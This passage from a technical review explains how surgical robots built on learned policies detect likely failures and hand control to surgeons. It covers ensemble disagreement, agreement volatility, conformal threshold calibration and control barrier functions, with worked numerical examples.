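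The trials contained almost equal numbers of successes and failures because of the cases the researchers set up. In separate baseline trials, the policy succeeded in all 20 familiar cases and in one of 15 unfamiliar ones, so an experimenter can produce nearly any failure rate by changing the proportion of unfamiliar cases. Testing an alarm on equal numbers of successes and failures is sensible, but some of the results do not carry over to a robot that fails less often.

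If the robot failed in 50 of every 1,000 operations and the alarm's two error rates stayed the same, the alarm would catch about 45 failures and miss about 5. It would also go off in about 200 of the 950 operations that would have succeeded. Only 18% of alarms would be correct, compared with 83% in the trials, so a surgeon might begin to ignore them. The failure rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, an improvement of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 47.5 in the trials.

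The error rates might also change. A grasp on the wrong side of an anchor barely moves the target, so the slope should reveal it. But failures in practice may include more borderline cases, such as a flap that moves most of the way and then stops. The alarm would probably miss more of these because their first movement would look successful.

### A single check after the first movement

The robot has to complete one movement before it can calculate the slope, so the alarm cannot prevent harm from that movement. The check also comes late in runs as short as those of Thach and colleagues, where the first movement is often about half of the task. The warning is early in that it comes before the failure is visible in the final shape.

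The alarm makes no further checks after that, so it cannot go off if the gripper loses its hold during the second movement or the surgeon cuts an attachment. A single check also gives no rule for returning control to the robot. *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) later added one, using a different measure.

Repeating the check at every step could stop many successful runs. If each check had an independent 21% chance of a false alarm, three checks would stop about half of them. The threshold would also fail at later steps, once the variance was under 0.310. Because variance cannot go below zero, it could no longer fall by 0.310, and the alarm would go off however well the run was going.

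The same limit applies at the first step. If the variance starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.02, the slope is −0.18 and the robot calls for help, although the variance has fallen by 90%. An ensemble that agrees closely from the start will always trigger the alarm. Measuring the fall as a fraction of the starting variance would avoid this, but that fraction becomes erratic when the starting variance is close to zero.

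This may explain why the positional rule raised false alarms when Thompson and colleagues tried the unchanged thresholds on a two-arm task. A person controlled the left arm throughout, and the ensemble controlled the right. Only one of the ten trials needed an intervention, but the rule flagged seven, including six of the nine successful trials. If the person's arm did part of the task, the ensemble's movements may have been shorter and its starting variance smaller. The researchers do not report the starting variances, and they conclude only that the positional threshold is too cautious for this task and needs recalibration.

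The rotational rule, which had been the worse one on single-arm tasks, raised one alarm in the ten trials, and that alarm was correct. Neither signal was better in both settings. Because only one failure occurred, the trials provide very little information about the missed-failure rate, whose exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 97.5%. The abstract's claim that the method generalises well to the two-armed task rests on this one failure and on a threshold that had performed poorly before.

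Another group (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a version of the signal in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their alarm used changes in positional disagreement among three policies that had learned from human demonstrations. Across four surgical tasks, it caught 32.2% of 320 failures and went off in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. In tissue retraction it caught 26 of 40 failures, but only 2 of the 10 in which the experimenters had restrained the tissue. The test differed from the original in that these policies acted about ten times per second on the physical robot, so the tissue had hardly moved between observations, whereas a DeformerNet step is a whole movement. Huang and colleagues also set the threshold to keep false alarms rare, which makes the alarm miss more failures.

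## What does agreement volatility add?

Agreement volatility is how quickly the networks' disagreement would change if the observed tissue were slightly different. A robot can calculate it before moving, whereas the variance slope requires a completed movement. *Agreement Volatility*, by Thompson and colleagues, proposed the measure at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025.

Suppose five networks almost agree on a 10 mm pull. If they would still almost agree when one edge of the flap was a millimetre higher, small errors in the depth image hardly matter. But if that change would lead two of them to predict a pull in the opposite direction, they may agree on this image only by chance.

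### The gradient of the variance

DeformerNet's current point cloud has 1,024 points with three coordinates each, so we can write it as a list $X$ of 3,072 numbers. Each of $M$ models turns $X$ into a translation $t_i$. With a mean translation of $\bar t$, the positional variance is

$$V(X) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|t_i-\bar t\|^2 .$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ of model $i$ is a matrix with 3 rows and 3,072 columns. Each entry gives the change in one component of the movement for a small change in one coordinate of the cloud. If $\bar J$ is the average of the Jacobians, the chain rule gives

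$$\nabla V = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(J_i-\bar J)^\top(t_i-\bar t) = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}J_i^\top(t_i-\bar t).$$

The deviations $t_i-\bar t$ sum to zero, so the average Jacobian cancels out of the gradient. A response that all the models share therefore has no effect on the gradient. For example, if the flap's edge rises by a millimetre and every model lengthens its pull by a millimetre, their disagreement stays the same.

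The formula weights each model's sensitivity by how far that model's prediction is from the mean, so outliers count most. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) also differentiates through an ensemble's mean and variance, but uses the derivatives to train classifiers. Agreement volatility leaves the trained networks unchanged and takes the derivative with respect to the tissue.

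An example with two models and a single input $x$ shows how the gradient differs from the variance:

| Outputs of the two models | Input | Variance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ and $-1$ | any $x$ | 1 | 0 |
| $+x$ and $-x$ | $x = 1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $+10x$ and $-10x$ | $x = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 2 |
| $+x$ and $-x$ | $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |

Models that output $+1$ and $-1$ everywhere have the same variance as models that output $+x$ and $-x$ at $x = 1$, so an alarm based on variance would treat the two cases alike, even though their gradients differ. The gradient can also be used to detect models that output $+10x$ and $-10x$ at $x = 0.01$, where their variance is only 0.01 but grows to 1.21 if the input rises to 0.11.

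A large variance can be harmful even when the gradient is zero. In the earlier example with the clamp, three models steered right and two steered left. If a small shift in the tissue would not change any model's choice, the gradient is close to zero, but the averaged movement still pushes the tissue into the clamp. Volatility is therefore useful alongside variance but is a poor replacement for it.

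### Where the measure is silent

When all the models agree exactly, every deviation $t_i-\bar t$ is zero and so is the gradient. This happens in the last row of the table, although the two models diverge as soon as $x$ moves away from zero. It also happens when five models make the same error, such as outputting 10 mm for a flap that needs 20 mm.

Close to exact agreement, the gradient is limited too. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

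$$\|\nabla V\| \le 2\sqrt{V}\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|J_i-\bar J\|^2}.$$

The first square root is the disagreement expressed as a standard deviation. The second, the spread of the models' sensitivities, is the new information. Agreement volatility depends on both, so it partly repeats what the variance already shows.

Suppose five models propose to move the gripper by 80%, 90%, 100%, 110% and 120% of the remaining distance $x$. Their variance is $0.02x^2$ and its gradient is $0.04x$. When the distance shrinks from 10 to 5 mm, the variance falls from 2 to 0.5 mm² and the gradient from 0.4 to 0.2 mm² per millimetre, although the models are no more reliable. Volatility therefore depends on the length of the planned movement, as variance does, but less strongly.

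The second derivative would reveal a fragile agreement that the gradient misses. Where all the models agree exactly, it is

$$\nabla^2 V = \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(J_i-\bar J)^\top(J_i-\bar J).$$

If two models predict $+x$ and $-x$, the second derivative of their variance at $x = 0$ is 2, while for two identical models it is zero. It therefore cannot reveal a mistake that all the models make in the same way for every similar point cloud.

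### A map of the tissue

The gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each tissue point. For point $p$, these three form a vector $g_p$, which points in the direction of movement that would raise the disagreement fastest. Its length is the volatility at that point:

$$a_p = \|g_p\| .$$

If $g_p = (0.3,\,0,\,0.4)$ in mm² per mm, then $a_p = 0.5$. Moving this point by 0.1 mm could change the variance by up to about 0.05 mm².

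Colouring each point by $a_p$ gives a map of the tissue. Thompson and colleagues present this as uncertainty attribution, which means tracing uncertainty back to parts of the input. A surgeon who receives a call for help could look first at the bright region, where the edge of the flap may have curled or an instrument may be hiding part of it.

The map is more informative than a single total. If all 1,024 points have a volatility of 0.01, the total, measured as the length of the whole gradient, is $0.01\sqrt{1024} = 0.32$. One point with a volatility of 0.32 and 1,023 points with none would give the same total. Evenly spread volatility suggests uncertainty about the overall shape, while a single volatile point might come from one bad depth reading.

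However, a bright point shows only that the disagreement is sensitive to that point's position. The tissue there may be normal, and the cause of a coming failure may lie elsewhere. For example, a hidden seam that holds the flap down does not appear in the point cloud, so no map of that cloud can mark it. A dark map doesn't prove that the models agree, because the map would also be dark if one model always output $+1$ and another always output $-1$.

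Taking the length of each vector separately can also exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose two neighbouring points have gradients of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ along the same axis. Both look bright, but neighbouring points on real tissue mostly move together, and if both shift by the same small distance, their effects cancel. Averaging the vectors over a small patch before taking their length would remove this artefact.

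*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) examines another way to build such maps. Its method divides each model's prediction among the parts of the input, then maps how much each part's share varies across the ensemble. This is valid only if the shares add up to the prediction. The lengths in a gradient map don't add up this way, so they can't be read as percentages of the total uncertainty. The paper also judges maps by several criteria at once. A surgical team could test a tissue map by rescanning the bright region from a better angle and checking whether the disagreement changes more than it does after rescanning a dark region.

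Researchers can also use uncertainty to decide where to measure. *ProbeMDE* (Jordan, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, uses an ensemble of models that estimate depth in surgical scenes from a single camera. The ensemble's uncertainty guides where the robot touches the scene, and the instrument's position then gives a depth measurement. For soft tissue, this addresses uncertainty about the surface, but an alarm for a learned policy must also cover uncertainty about the movement.

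### The rotational version

The rotational volatility is the size of the gradient of the rotational disagreement, which is the average of the angles $\theta_i$ between the models' rotations and the mean rotation. Differentiating the formula for the angle gives

$$\nabla\theta_i = -\frac{1}{2\sin\theta_i}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat R_i^\top\hat R).$$

The division by $\sin\theta_i$ causes a problem when the models agree. Suppose two models turn the gripper by $+x$ and $-x$ degrees about the same axis. The average angle from the mean is $|x|$, so the gradient has size 1 however small $x$ is, and it doesn't exist at $x = 0$. Two almost identical rotations would then produce as much volatility as two very different ones. Averaging the squared angles avoids this, because the gradient becomes $2x$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as $x$ does.

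The mean rotation causes a second numerical problem, because the standard derivative of the singular value decomposition divides by differences between the squared stretching factors. When the models agree closely, all three factors are close to 1 and these differences almost vanish. The mean rotation itself still changes smoothly, so a formula that differentiates it directly avoids dividing by nearly zero. Code that relies on automatic differentiation is worth checking for this problem, since the rotational signal may otherwise be least reliable when the robot's uncertainty appears lowest.

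### How volatility relates to the variance slope

If the tissue changes only slightly from one step to the next, from $X_0$ to $X_1$, the chain rule connects the variance slope to the gradient:

$$V(X_1)-V(X_0) \approx \nabla V(X_0)\cdot(X_1-X_0) = \sum_p g_p\cdot\Delta x_p .$$

Here $\Delta x_p$ is the movement of point $p$. The variance slope is thus the gradient projected onto the direction in which the tissue moved, multiplied by the size of the movement. Agreement volatility uses only the gradient's length, which limits how much any small movement of a given size could change the disagreement.

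In the example of five models that propose 80% to 120% of the remaining distance, the gradient of the variance at 10 mm from the goal is 0.4. Moving 1 mm towards the goal lowers the variance by 0.38 mm², and moving 1 mm away raises it by 0.42 mm². The volatility is the same before either movement, so high volatility can precede a good movement that reduces the disagreement. The slope has a sign, so it can distinguish movement towards the goal from movement away from it.

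The approximation is also inaccurate for large movements. If the gripper covers half the distance at once, the gradient predicts a fall of 2 mm², but the variance falls by only 1.5 mm². DeformerNet often finishes in one or two movements, so its slopes are usually outside the range where the formula is accurate. With real point clouds, calculating the projection would also require tracking each spot on the tissue, because the program selects 1,024 new points at different spots after each movement.

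Unlike the slope, volatility uses only one cloud, so it cannot reflect how the tissue responded to a movement. But the robot can calculate it at any moment, even while a person is moving the instrument, which makes it suitable for deciding when to give control back.

### What "second-order" means

Thompson and colleagues call agreement volatility a second-order metric because they treat the variance as first-order and its sensitivity to the input as second-order. Mathematically, the metric is the size of the variance's first derivative with respect to the input.

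Other researchers use the same term for something unrelated. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) measures uncertainty in classification with second-order distributions, which are probability distributions over probability distributions. For example, a network may estimate that a grasp has an 80% chance of success, which is an ordinary distribution over two outcomes. A second-order distribution describes how sure we are of the 80%. An ensemble approximates it with several estimates, such as 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%.

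If $q$ is the uncertain probability of success, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

For the five estimates, the first part is 0.1598 and the second is 0.0002, so almost all the uncertainty is about how this grasp will turn out rather than about the probability itself. The calculation keeps the input fixed, so it cannot show whether the estimates would stay close to each other if the flap moved by a millimetre. Conversely, agreement volatility does not produce a distribution over distributions from DeformerNet's ensemble, which outputs movements without probabilities.

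Another meaning appears in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), which studies robots that follow written instructions. One of its measures is the second difference of successive actions, $a_t-2a_{t-1}+a_{t-2}$. Actions of 2, 4 and 6 mm give zero because they change steadily, while actions of 2, 6 and 2 mm give $-8$ mm. The measure detects jerky motion over time and needs only one model.

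### The two-way handover experiment

The robot in *Early Failure Detection* could only ask for help. The system in *Agreement Volatility* also decides when the robot should resume, so control can pass in both directions during one manipulation. Thompson and colleagues tested it on tissue with the dVRK. According to a machine-written summary of the study on the website Deep Paper, the tissue was excised chicken and the system used a support vector machine to make the decision. This classifier learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples and places it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here the two groups are situations in which the robot should act and those in which a person should.

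According to the summary, the classifier takes variance and volatility as inputs, each for position and rotation. The extra inputs can help because the classifier can combine them. For example, a threshold on variance alone cannot separate a case with a variance of 1 and a gradient of 0 from one with a variance of 1 and a gradient of 2, but a boundary drawn in both dimensions can. The training objective also includes separate penalties for a missed failure and an unnecessary request, so the researchers can make the robot more or less cautious.

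Deep Paper lists three conditions:

- the robot works alone
- the classifier uses only the variance
- the classifier uses both the variance and the volatility

The comparison between the two classifiers matters most, because any system that can call a competent person should beat a robot that works alone. Thompson and colleagues report in the abstract that agreement volatility improved success rates and reduced reliance on human intervention by 10% relative to the variance-only baseline. According to the summary, the higher success rate came from both classifiers, which would mean volatility mainly saved human work.

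The 10% reduction could be relative or in percentage points, but either would be a modest gain. For example, if a person was in control 50% of the time under the variance-only classifier, a relative reduction of 10% would lower this to 45%, while a reduction of ten percentage points would lower it to 40%.

An effect of this size takes many trials to establish. Suppose the measure is the share of runs in which a person intervenes, and the baseline is 50%. An experimenter would need about 385 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% at the 5% significance level, and about 1,560 to detect a fall to 45%. Measuring the share of time under human control requires fewer runs. If that share typically varies by 20 percentage points between runs, about 63 runs per condition would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. Starting each condition from the same piece of tissue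 in the same position could reduce the number further. The abstract gives the 10% without a confidence interval, so it's best to treat the figure as a promising first result.

None of the three conditions used the variance slope, so the experiment does not show which of the group's two signals works better. It also does not show whether the gain required an ensemble gradient. Distance to the goal affects volatility, as the example of the five percentages showed, so a classifier might have gained as much from receiving that distance directly. Adding the distance as an input to the variance-only classifier would test this.

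### Computing cost and sensor noise

Agreement volatility takes little compute for an ensemble of this size and should not slow DeformerNet noticeably. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, gives the product $J_i^\top(t_i-\bar t)$ in a single backward pass. The program therefore doesn't have to construct the Jacobians, which would have 9,216 entries per model. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so computing the variance and its gradient takes about three times as long as computing the variance alone. The rotational gradient adds another backward pass.

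The amount of computation also grows only in proportion to the number of models. Gillis and colleagues contrast this with measures that compare every model with every other. Such a measure needs 20 ordered comparisons for five models and 2,450 for fifty.

Noise in the depth camera affects the result in two ways. First, it shifts the measured variance. If every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variance fluctuates by about

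$$\sigma\,\|\nabla V\| .$$

With a total gradient of 0.32 mm² per millimetre, noise of 1 mm changes the disagreement by about 0.32 mm². Agreement volatility can therefore serve as a margin of error for the disagreement, even without a classifier. If the alarm threshold were 1 mm², a variance of 0.9 mm² would be a weak reason to continue, because the next image of the same tissue could easily give 1.1 mm².

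In practice, neighbouring points often share depth errors, for instance where light reflects off wet tissue. The fluctuation may then be larger or smaller than the formula gives, depending on whether the gradients in the affected patch reinforce or cancel each other.

Second, noise affects the gradient itself. A neural network's output can change continuously while its slope jumps, because common types of unit switch between two slopes at a fixed point. Two almost identical point clouds may therefore give different volatility maps. Averaging the gradient over several images of motionless tissue would help, and the amount the gradient varies between images would show how far to trust the map.

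The gradient also misses some changes in the preprocessing. If the tissue shifts slightly, a point near the gripper may suddenly gain or lose the mark DeformerNet uses to locate the grasp, and the selection of the 1,024 points may change too, but the gradient treats both the marks and the selection as fixed. A poor segmentation that adds a strip of the neighbouring organ changes the cloud far more than any infinitesimal movement, so the gradient gives little indication of how the ensemble would respond to it.

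### Testing consistency with perturbed inputs

One can change the input slightly and run the models again instead of calculating a gradient. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) did this for classifiers with two possible outcomes, to decide which predictions to send to a human expert. They use the term "Rashomon set" for a collection of models that are about equally accurate but may disagree about individual cases.

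For $M$ models that output probabilities $f_k$ and $S$ randomly perturbed copies $v_j$ of the input $x$, their consistency score is

$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x)-\tfrac12\right| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}|f_k(x)-f_k(v_j)| .$$

The first term is how far the average prediction is from 50%. The second is the average change in each model's prediction when the input is perturbed slightly. If five models predict an average success probability of 80% for a grasp, and the perturbations change their predictions by an average of 5 percentage points, the score is $0.30-0.05 = 0.25$. If the average change is 35 points, the score is $-0.05$, and the case should go to an expert.

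This score can detect a fragile agreement that agreement volatility misses. Suppose two models output $0.8+x$ and $0.8-x$. At $x = 0$ they agree exactly, so the variance of their outputs and its gradient are both zero. But changing $x$ by 0.1 in either direction changes each model's output by 0.1 and lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a small ensemble is likely to score nearly as well as the average of the whole Rashomon set, for cases on which the whole set is consistent. If every model stays within 0.05 of that average and perturbations change each answer by at most 0.05, their bound for 100 perturbations gives the probability that the ensemble's score falls short by no more than 0.1. This probability is at least 67% for five models and more than 99.9% for twenty. They describe the bound as conservative, and in their experiments even small ensembles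 usually recognised nearly all the consistent cases.

They tested the method on language tasks and on tables of data, such as bank records. Auditing an ensemble instead of a single model let far fewer wrong predictions pass unchecked and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. In some settings, a stricter threshold brought the share of unchecked errors close to zero. They also warn that consistent models can all be wrong at the same time.

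Agreement volatility would need some changes to work on a surgical robot. DeformerNet outputs a movement rather than a probability, so there is no 50% point from which to measure distance. With 5 models and 100 perturbations, each check would also need 500 extra forward passes, although a graphics processor can run many of them at once. A small random change to all 3,072 coordinates mostly roughens the surface, and it typically alters the variance only about one fifty-fifth as much as a change of the same total size along the gradient. Neither kind of change necessarily resembles a real deformation. Bending the point cloud smoothly, shifting an edge or removing a patch would be closer to what happens to tissue and cameras.

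The larger difficulty is that a good policy should respond to the tissue. If the flap's edge moves by a millimetre, the right movement may also change by a millimetre, and a score that penalises every change would count this against the networks. Agreement volatility avoids the problem because the response the models share cancels out. A perturbation test for movements could do the same by subtracting the average change from each model's change and measuring what remains. For small perturbations, this would capture the spread of the models' sensitivities, even where the models agree exactly and the gradient is zero.

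## How is an alarm threshold set, and what happens after the alarm?

Whichever signal a robot computes, someone has to choose the value that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that would have gone well. The best compromise depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed failure may injure the patient, while a false alarm takes up a surgeon's attention.

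### Weighing the two errors

Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the extra cost of a failure that the alarm misses, compared with one that it catches. If the current run has a probability $p$ of failing, continuing costs $pC_M$ on average and stopping costs $(1-p)C_F$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should stop as soon as the probability of failure exceeds about 1%.

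An ensemble's variance is not a probability, so the threshold $t$ has to come from the values seen in successful and failed runs. If a share $\pi$ of all runs fail, the expected cost per run is

$$\pi\, m(t)\, C_M + (1-\pi)\, a(t)\, C_F ,$$

where $m(t)$ is the missed-failure rate and $a(t)$ the false-alarm rate at that threshold.

Suppose a score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in successful runs and on 2.5 in failed ones. (This is roughly the separation of the positional slope in Thompson and colleagues' calibration runs.) The cheapest threshold is then

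$$t = 1.25 + \frac{1}{2.5}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\, C_M}.$$

The table assumes that 5% of runs fail.

| $C_M / C_F$ | Best threshold | Missed failures per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.78 | 12 | 35 |
| 19 | 1.25 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 1.4 | 265 |
| 1,000 | −0.34 | 0.1 | 600 |

The midpoint between the two groups is the best threshold only if a missed failure is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because successes are 19 times as common as failures. If a missed failure is 100 times as bad, the errors made at the midpoint are together as bad as 630 false alarms per 1,000 runs, compared with about 400 at the best threshold. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold interrupts almost two thirds of the successful runs, so the robot saves the surgeon little work.

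There is no agreed way to weigh torn tissue against minutes of a surgeon's time. The rule also requires the distribution of scores in failed runs, and a new robot may have few recorded failures.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration needs only successful runs, and it lets the designer choose the acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ in advance. Huang and colleagues used it to set the threshold of their disagreement alarm. The procedure is short:

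1. Choose a score that tends to be higher when something is wrong.
2. Record $N$ successful runs that were not part of the training data.
3. Keep only the highest score from each run, since one high value is enough to trigger the alarm.
4. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In later runs, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds that value.

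Huang and colleagues had 19 successful runs per task and a target of 5%. Since $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, they set the threshold at the 19th-smallest peak, which was the largest. If a new successful run is comparable to the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. With nine runs, the lowest possible target is 10%, and a target of 1% takes at least 99 runs.

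This limits false alarms but not missed failures. A score of random numbers would meet the same 5% bound while catching only about 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues' disagreement alarm stayed within its false-alarm target but missed about two thirds of the failures.

A constant threshold can also be too lenient. If disagreement always peaks harmlessly during the grasp, that peak sets the limit for the whole run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls a constant threshold simple but conservative. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) instead computes the average score at each time step and places a band around it, so the limit can be high during the grasp and low afterwards. When Huang and colleagues tried such a band on their disagreement alarm, the alarm caught the same share of failures and raised three false alarms in 80 successful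 runs instead of two.

An unusual run can still succeed. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a second step, in which a model that interprets images and text discards harmless deviations, such as an irrelevant change in the scene. Because this filter can only remove alarms, it does not weaken the bound on false alarms, but it can discard a correct alarm.

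### Small samples, new tissue and combined signals

The 5% bound is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have recorded. A hospital would probably calibrate its robot once and then use it on many patients, so an unlucky set would affect all of them. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem using a program that lists the possible tissue types in a microscope image. They calibrated the lists to include the right type 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibration sets produced lists that included the right type less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none of the sets did.

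Kladny and colleagues also give a formula for the reliability of one fixed calibration set. When the threshold is the largest of 19 peaks, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds $r$ is at most

$$(1-r)^{19}.$$

For $r = 10\%$ this probability is 0.135, so up to one calibration in seven could produce an alarm with more than twice the intended false-alarm rate. With 199 runs and the same target, it would be about 0.4%.

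Even a large calibration set helps only if new runs resemble the old ones. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration runs and the new run does not depend on their order. New tissue, a new camera or a retrained policy can violate this condition. For example, if a team calibrates on chicken and then operates on a shinier organ that doubles the models' usual disagreement, far more than 5% of successful runs may trigger the alarm.

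Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, saw a severe version of this with a simulated robot arm under normal conditions. They had set a threshold from movements sampled separately, but errors were five to ten times larger when the arm ran continuously, so the alarm went off on more than 98% of time steps. Resetting the threshold after 300 steps of normal operation reduced this to less than 1%.

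Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) describe their work in *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* as the first use of conformal prediction for surgical guidance. Their program takes 64 frames of endoscopic video from pituitary surgery and forecasts the direction and distance the instrument will move over the next eight. Conformal calibration turns each forecast into a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. They used videos from six patients for calibration and from four others for testing.

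With a target of 60%, the ranges for direction contained the true value 59.7% of the time. But direction and distance were both within their ranges only 31 to 33% of the time, and 44 to 46% with a target of 70%, as expected when either range can miss. A standard correction, which halves the permitted error for each range, brought the joint figures close to the targets. However, at the 70% target the corrected direction ranges covered more than 200 of the 360 possible degrees, which makes them of little use to a surgeon.

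The same arithmetic applies to an alarm with several signals. If the positional and rotational thresholds each allow 5% false alarms, an alarm triggered by either one may have a false alarm rate of up to 10%. Keeping the total at 5% requires a 2.5% target for each signal, and therefore at least 39 successful runs.

Six patients are also a small sample for calibration, however many frames they provide, because frames from the same patient resemble each other. When Sangalli and colleagues reshuffled the calibration and test data, the coverage for distance varied by about 10 to 13 percentage points. In two of the three published reviews of their paper, the reviewers objected that it covered only one type of operation and that no surgeons had evaluated the forecasts.

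### How many failures does a test need?

To limit missed failures, researchers have to test the alarm on runs that fail. Suppose it catches all $n$ failures in a test. The highest miss rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the alarm must catch about 300 test failures in a row to support a miss rate below 1%. If it misses one, the test needs about 475 failures in total.

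At a failure rate of 5%, a team would have to observe about 6,000 runs to collect 300 failures. Causing failures on purpose is much faster, but the result applies only to the kinds of failure the team caused. Huang and colleagues collected 320 failures, inducing 230 of them, but these covered 20 types with 10 or 20 examples each. An alarm that catches all ten examples of one type could still miss about a quarter of failures of that type.

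Researchers could also apply the conformal method to failed runs. If they set the threshold at the lowest peak score among 19 failures, a new failure would have at most a 5% chance of staying below it. This assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, which is a stronger assumption than for successes because a robot can fail in ways nobody has seen before. The score would also have to reach its peak before the damage occurs.

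### Stop, hand over or restrict movement

An alarm is useful only if the response makes the situation safer. The main options suit different situations:

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold still | The next movement could do harm, and the tissue can safely stay where it is | The tissue remains under tension while the patient breathes |
| Hand over to the surgeon | The task needs judgement, a new grasp or a cut | The surgeon takes control without fully understanding the situation |
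| Restrict movement | The robot can still make progress within known limits | A slow or short movement can still be the wrong one |

A robot can combine these responses, for example by stopping first and then handing over control. Empleo and colleagues designed their suturing system to combine a handover with a restriction on movement.

In the simulator, the gripper already holds a curved needle and has to push it into a suture pad at the correct entry point. A program with access to the exact positions of the needle and the entry point generated about 100 demonstrations for training. Each diffusion policy receives the last four observations (camera images and the arm's joint positions) and generates the next eight movements. The robot carries out the first four movements of the average of all the policies' sequences, and then the policies run again.

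To detect unfamiliar states, the researchers first ran the policies in familiar scenes and fitted a normal distribution to the measured disagreement. In later runs, a likelihood ratio test compares how well this distribution explains a new value with how well the best-fitting alternative does:

$$\lambda = \frac{L(\hat\theta_0 \mid x)}{L(\hat\theta \mid x)} .$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the value $x$, $\hat\theta_0$ describes the familiar distribution, and $\hat\theta$ describes the alternative. A ratio near 1 means the value looks familiar. In the simplest version of the test, $\lambda = e^{-z^2/2}$, where $z$ is the distance from the mean of the familiar distribution in standard deviations. At the 5% level that Empleo and colleagues chose, the system would then treat any value more than 1.96 standard deviations from that mean as unfamiliar and return control to the surgeon before the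 robot moves.

This 5% applies to each check, whereas the conformal 5% applies to a whole run. With 20 independent checks, 64% of normal runs would raise at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because successive checks are usually similar. Calibrating on the peak of each run would avoid the problem. A normal distribution is also a questionable model for a measure that cannot be negative and is sometimes very high.

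Empleo and colleagues tested the detector by dropping the needle and by moving the camera or the pad. In another 27 runs, the pad moved after the needle had entered it, a state absent from the training data, and the detector responded at around step 70. They left the handover switched off in all these tests to see how the policies would behave. The policies often attempted corrections, and the journal version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), gives compensation for a moving pad as an example. Some of the alarms may therefore have been false, but the researchers report no success counts from which to calculate the detector's error rates.

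### A barrier around the safe region

The restriction on movement is a control barrier function. It keeps the needle tip inside a region that a person has marked as safe, whatever the policies predict. Empleo and colleagues used an ellipsoid around the suture, described by

$$h(x) = 1 - (d_1/a)^2 - (d_2/b)^2 - (d_3/c)^2,$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the tip's distances from the centre along the ellipsoid's three axes, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are half the lengths of those axes. The function is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and negative outside. The instrument's velocity $v$ must satisfy the barrier inequality

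$$\nabla h(x)\cdot v \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the tip may approach the boundary; it is not a false-alarm rate. The gradient $\nabla h$ points inwards. Empleo and colleagues scale it to length 1, so the left side is the tip's inward speed, which is negative when the tip moves outwards. The outward speed therefore cannot exceed $\alpha h(x)$.

Suppose the region is a sphere with a radius of 10 mm and $\alpha$ is 10 mm per second. At 6 mm from the centre, $h$ is 0.64 and the tip may move outwards at up to 6.4 mm per second. At 9 mm the limit is 1.9 mm per second, and at the boundary it is zero. If the policy outputs an outward velocity of 8 mm per second at 6 mm from the centre, the filter subtracts 1.6 mm per second and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

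The barrier does not rely on the models' disagreement, so it still works when they all agree on a wrong prediction. It can also remain active while a surgeon controls the instrument. But it limits only the position of the tip, so a needle can still tear tissue inside the ellipsoid if the tissue is stiffer than expected. The ellipsoid must also move with the patient.

The guarantee also requires a controller that follows the corrected velocity quickly, but the simulator could run the control loop only about once per second. In the example, a tip that started 6 mm from the centre and moved outwards at the permitted 6.4 mm per second for one second would end up 2.4 mm outside the sphere. Empleo and colleagues therefore tested the filter offline, on a recorded needle path, where it kept the tip inside the ellipsoid. They expect the delay to matter less on the dVRK, which accepts at least 100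 commands per second, although slack in its cables could make the arm deviate from the commanded velocity.

### Margins that grow with uncertainty

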